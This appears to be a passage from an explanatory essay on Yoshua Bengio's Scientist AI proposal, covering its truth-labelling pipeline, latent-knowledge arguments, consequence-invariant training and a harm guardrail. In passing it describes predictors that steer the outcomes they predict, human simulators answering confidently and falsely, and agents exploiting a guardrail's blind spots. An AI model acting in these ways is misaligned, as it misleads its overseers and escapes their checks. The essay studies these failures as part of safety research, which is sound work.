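A good test would use the questions on which Gekhman and colleagues' probe recognized a right answer that the model never produced. If a decoder could state those answers from the activations on the question alone, it would do what neither the probe nor ordinary prompting could. To show that the answers came from the target model, researchers would need a decoder that didn't already know them. A copy of the target would be unsuitable because these facts come from its original training, not from later fine-tuning. A decoder can be built from a different model,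 but this would put it at a disadvantage, since there is evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

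## Scientist AI: a predictor built to be queried about truth

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025, wants to train a predictor from the start to answer questions about what is true. He calls the design Scientist AI. Other researchers add probes and decoders to networks that somebody else trained to predict text.

Scientist AI combines Byrnes's two ideas. Labels in the training data separate what people have claimed from what somebody has verified, much like a flag for reliable text. The model outputs the probability that a statement is true, rather than predicting the next word. Users ask about the world by writing the question in the form reserved for verified statements.

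### Explanations written as sentences

The first detailed account, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions based on those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with a Predictor and an Explainer.

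The Predictor, Q, receives a statement y and some context x, and estimates

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

P₀ is the prior, the probability distribution before any data is seen, and it favours theories with short descriptions. D is the training data. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of y given the prior and the data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a model of the whole world, so the Predictor approximates it.

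The Predictor can answer quickly in a single pass. For a slower answer, the Explainer generates statements that might be relevant to the question, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. A program then samples several sets of truth values for these statements, gets the probability of the queried statement y under each set, and averages the results. This might give a more confident answer about a mathematical conjecture, because a good proof sketch is stronger evidence than a first impression.

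The proposed statements are latent variables. In most models, a latent variable is an unnamed number that people have to interpret, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In Scientist AI, each one is a sentence in ordinary language, so a user should be able to read the explanation and ask about any part of it.

### Separating claims from facts

The labelling step is meant to turn all the training text into true statements. Bengio (2025) called it a "truthification pipeline" in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, and the 2026 paper calls it epistemic contextualization.

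If somebody posts that X, the pipeline records it as "someone wrote that X", along with the author, place and date. That record is true even if X is false. Similarly, a greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that a particular person said it. Only direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs are recorded simply as "X". If it is unclear which kind a sentence is, the pipeline treats it as a claim, and Bengio treats even statements in scientific papers as claims.

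Earlier experiments labeled texts with their web addresses, but the network still learned to predict the text. In Scientist AI, the label changes which question the model answers. The model can also use the recorded sources to give more weight to reliable ones, and experiments with tagged sources suggest that ordinary training can teach this.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that a predictor trained this way has no incentive to imitate undesirable text. For example, the model treats a threat in the data as something a person wrote, and has to explain why they wrote it.

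Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling has to achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

### One myth, two probabilities

Suppose X is the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and 70% of web pages on the subject assert it (the figures here are invented). If the model is asked how likely the next page on the subject is to assert X, it should answer about 70%, as a text predictor would.

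To judge whether X is true, the model has to explain why so many people say it. Suppose X starts at a probability of 50%. The belief would become popular with probability 80% if X were true and 40% even if X were false, because the noise sounds harmful. The belief's popularity then raises the odds of X from 1:1 to 2:1. The data also include X-ray measurements that show no difference between people who crack their knuckles and people who don't. If that result has a probability of 5% if X is true and 90% if X is false, the odds fall to 2 × 0.05/0.90, or about 0.11, which is a probability of 10%.

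| Statement | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The next page on the subject says that X | 70% |
| X, from the popularity of the belief alone | 67% |
| X, after the X-ray measurements | 10% |

The second row shows that separating claims from facts is not enough to refute a myth. Without the measurements, the model would still assign X a probability above 50%. That may be a fair reading of the evidence, but it doesn't help someone trying to avoid a popular misconception.

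The answer also depends on whether the model accounts for people copying one another. If it treated seven pages as independent witnesses, each doubling the odds, the odds of X would reach 128:1 before the X-rays, and the final probability of X would be about 88%. A widely repeated falsehood can therefore still be rated as probable if the model accounts poorly for how beliefs spread.

### From verified statements to ones nobody can check

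Verified statements will be rare outside mathematics and science, so the model might never learn to use the factual form for anything else. Bengio and colleagues' remedy is a rule for the Explainer. Whenever a record says that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include X itself among the possible explanations. The model then has to fit

P(claim) = P(X) · P(claim | X) + P(not X) · P(claim | not X)

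Training compares the left-hand side with what people wrote, and gradient descent adjusts every term on the right. This trains the model to assign a probability to X even on subjects where nobody has verified anything.

But the equation has more than one solution. If P(X) is 0.2 and people make the claim 90% of the time when X is true and 65% when it is false, the total probability of the claim is 0.18 + 0.52 = 0.70. If P(X) is 0.8 and the two rates are swapped, the total is still 0.70. Contrast-consistent search had the same problem, since its loss didn't determine which end of a direction meant "true".

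Bengio and colleagues expect the rest of the data to determine what each statement means. The same words appear in verified facts, claims, paraphrases and translations, and whether a statement is true has to be consistent with which other statements imply or contradict it. A model that gave the words a different meaning would need a longer and more awkward explanation of the data, which training should discourage. This probably rules out a simple swap of true and false.

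This less clearly rules out a model that interprets "X" as "well-informed people believe X". By the time a statement counts as verified, well-informed people usually believe it, so the verified records fit both interpretations. Beliefs also explain what people write more directly than facts do. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will still be central to the best explanations, because one fact can account for many people's claims in different places and languages. That seems plausible, but a model could represent both the fact and the belief and still take "X" to mean the belief.

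The dates in the records might help, because a model that had learned "what the experts of the day believe" would do badly wherever later measurements contradicted those experts. But "what experts will eventually believe" would also fit all of these cases.

When someone at the talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He had arguments that the meanings of the latent statements shouldn't drift, but couldn't rule it out. He suggested checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model would give. That should catch a gross misreading, but it is a weak test for the subtler problem, because an ordinary language model learned from the same human writing.

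The 2026 paper proposes more useful tests, including whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether the factual form works on kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as claims. There is good reason to run these tests, because the truth probes did worse than guessing on negated sentences.

### Bengio's way around eliciting latent knowledge

Bengio doesn't claim to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. His argument is that a safety check can do without a full solution, and it goes roughly like this:

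1. The model can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether its probability for a statement is close to 1, close to 0 or in between.
2. With enough data and computing power, training on statements that are certainly true or false will make its confident answers reliable.
3. The failure that remains is that the model answers "unknown" about something it could have worked out.
4. Future harm is uncertain, but a statement that its probability lies between 90% and 95% is definitely true or false, given the data and the prior. The model can therefore learn to answer questions about risk reliably too.
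5. A safety check can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act, so knowledge that the model withholds does no damage.

The Scientist AI proposal depends mostly on the claim that confident answers become reliable. Bengio and colleagues make this precise by proving that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare as training continues. With their tolerance set at 0.1, an answer is overconfident if the Predictor assigns a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

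However, the proof *assumes* that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions users will ask. An overconfident answer is off by more than 0.05, and under this assumption errors of that size disappear, so the result follows immediately. A human simulator could match every verified statement in training and still report with confidence that a stolen diamond is in its vault. Such a model hasn't converged to a posterior that accounts for the evidence of theft, so the assumption excludes it, but the proof doesn't show how training would avoid producing it.

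The step about uncertain harms has a similar weakness. If the Predictor is always within 0.02 of the posterior, an answer between 0.92 and 0.93 shows that the posterior lies between 0.90 and 0.95. But developers can calculate exact posteriors only in small, artificial cases, so they can't supply checked examples for the questions that matter. The posterior can also be wrong about the world if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean faithful to the evidence, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

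Bengio said in the talk that this is not a complete solution, and the paper also describes the problem as only partially mitigated. Beliefs that the model can't put into words could stay hidden inside the network. That may be tolerable for a safety check, but "unknown" is the failure that matters to anyone trying to get knowledge out of the model. The argument doesn't guarantee that a model will say more than people could have deduced for themselves.

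### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with aims of its own. They require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers fix the data beforehand, as Byrnes proposed in 2019, and they can't choose between versions of the model by how well each version's predictions turn out after release.

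One of the paper's examples shows what this is meant to prevent. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing a prediction influences the move. Any probability between 25% and 75% becomes correct once it is published. A predictor could therefore be perfectly accurate while steering the number towards 10. If left and right are otherwise interchangeable, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images, so it can't push towards 10 from both sides. The paper acknowledges that it could still push towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

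The main theorem concerns predictors that are dangerous even behind a guardrail. The guardrail is a check, made with the Predictor itself, on how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm compared with withholding it. Now sort all possible predictors into groups with about the same training loss. For any stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

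The proof is short once C is assumed to be finite, and the bound is useful only if C · R is small. Bengio and colleagues say neither number can be computed directly in practice. Random weights almost never predict well, so developers can't simply sample the low-loss predictors they would want to use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says the chance of a dangerous result is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", and this claim depends mostly on those conditions.

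The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, independently of the others, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper describes the 1% as illustrative and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the intuition depends heavily on independence. A network's mistakes often have a common cause. For example, a network that underrates harm whenever a message sounds caring could misjudge thousands of these messages at once. This could happen without any hidden plan if training failed to correct that one bias.

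### What LawZero has tested

The 2026 paper contains theorems and arguments but no experiments. LawZero's research page lists an experiment in which researchers disturbed one sentence in a text by masking or adding noise to a model's activations, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were often perfectly accurate. The result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

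Researchers could run a first test before the full system is built. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start the Predictor from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one on labelled data with the new objective could provide evidence of better reasoning and safety. Researchers could test such a model on questions where popular belief and fact differ, such as those in TruthfulQA, asking each in both the "people say" form and the factual one.

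Bengio is much more confident than results like these justify. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals are possible.

### Cost

A guardrail less capable than the agent it checks may miss the agent's deception. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio, when he launched LawZero, said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent and that this would take training on the scale of the leading AI systems. LawZero had $30 million at the time. The design also adds the work of converting the training text and having the Explainer propose explanations during training.

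Bengio and colleagues reply that labelled data contain everything the original text did, so a Predictor could in principle match a language model with the same architecture, data and computing power. They call this an engineering requirement that they haven't verified. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for more. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

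### Errors among the verified statements

A false statement does limited damage if the data record it as a claim, but much more if they record it as a *fact*, because the posterior treats everything in the data as certain. If the pipeline enters the knuckle myth as a fact, the myth's probability becomes 1, and no amount of X-ray evidence can lower it.

When asked about poisoned data, Bengio replied that the pipeline should use the factual form only for statements known to be true, and that developers must verify that a page came from the site named in its record. The paper adds checks on data quality and recommends that the system answer less often when the data are in doubt.

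These precautions are sensible, but the line between claim and fact is less clear than they imply. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. This is a conclusion from many measurements, not a single measurement or a proof, so somebody must have decided it was certain enough. A strict standard keeps out more errors but leaves fewer verified statements to teach the model what the factual form means. A lenient standard would gradually fill the data with whatever the people applying it agree on.

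### Agency returning through the questions

After Bengio's talk, an audience member pointed out that a model that can predict what an agent would do can help someone build an agent. Bengio agreed that software could turn the Predictor into an agent by querying it about what an agent would do to reach a goal. He replied that the user would control this agency, and that users who don't want it can stick to factual questions.

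A system that asks the Predictor only factual questions could still act as an agent. "The quickest way to win this contract starts with an email to the rival's client" is a statement about the world, and it may be true. A program could have the Predictor rate thousands of such statements, carry out the action described in the best one, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may then be an agent, but argue that its goal would at least be visible in code that people can audit, instead of hidden in the weights. That is an advantage over an agent trained by reinforcement learning, though they leave the safety of such systems, and deliberate misuse, for later work.

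The guardrail is meant to stop harmful steps, but it can let through many small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 0.1%, and each of 100 answers raises the odds by 5%. If the increases multiply, the odds grow by a factor of about 130 and the chance reaches roughly 12%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment needs a limit on total risk as well as on the risk from each answer. They also note that the guardrail assumes withholding an answer is safe, which won't be true in every emergency.

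An agent might also learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio said developers will have to design agents not to do this, and that he has plans for it. The problem arises to some degree even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, because searching through many actions for one that passes the check will favour actions whose harm the Predictor underestimates. Steiner made much the same objection in 2019 to Byrnes's proposal.
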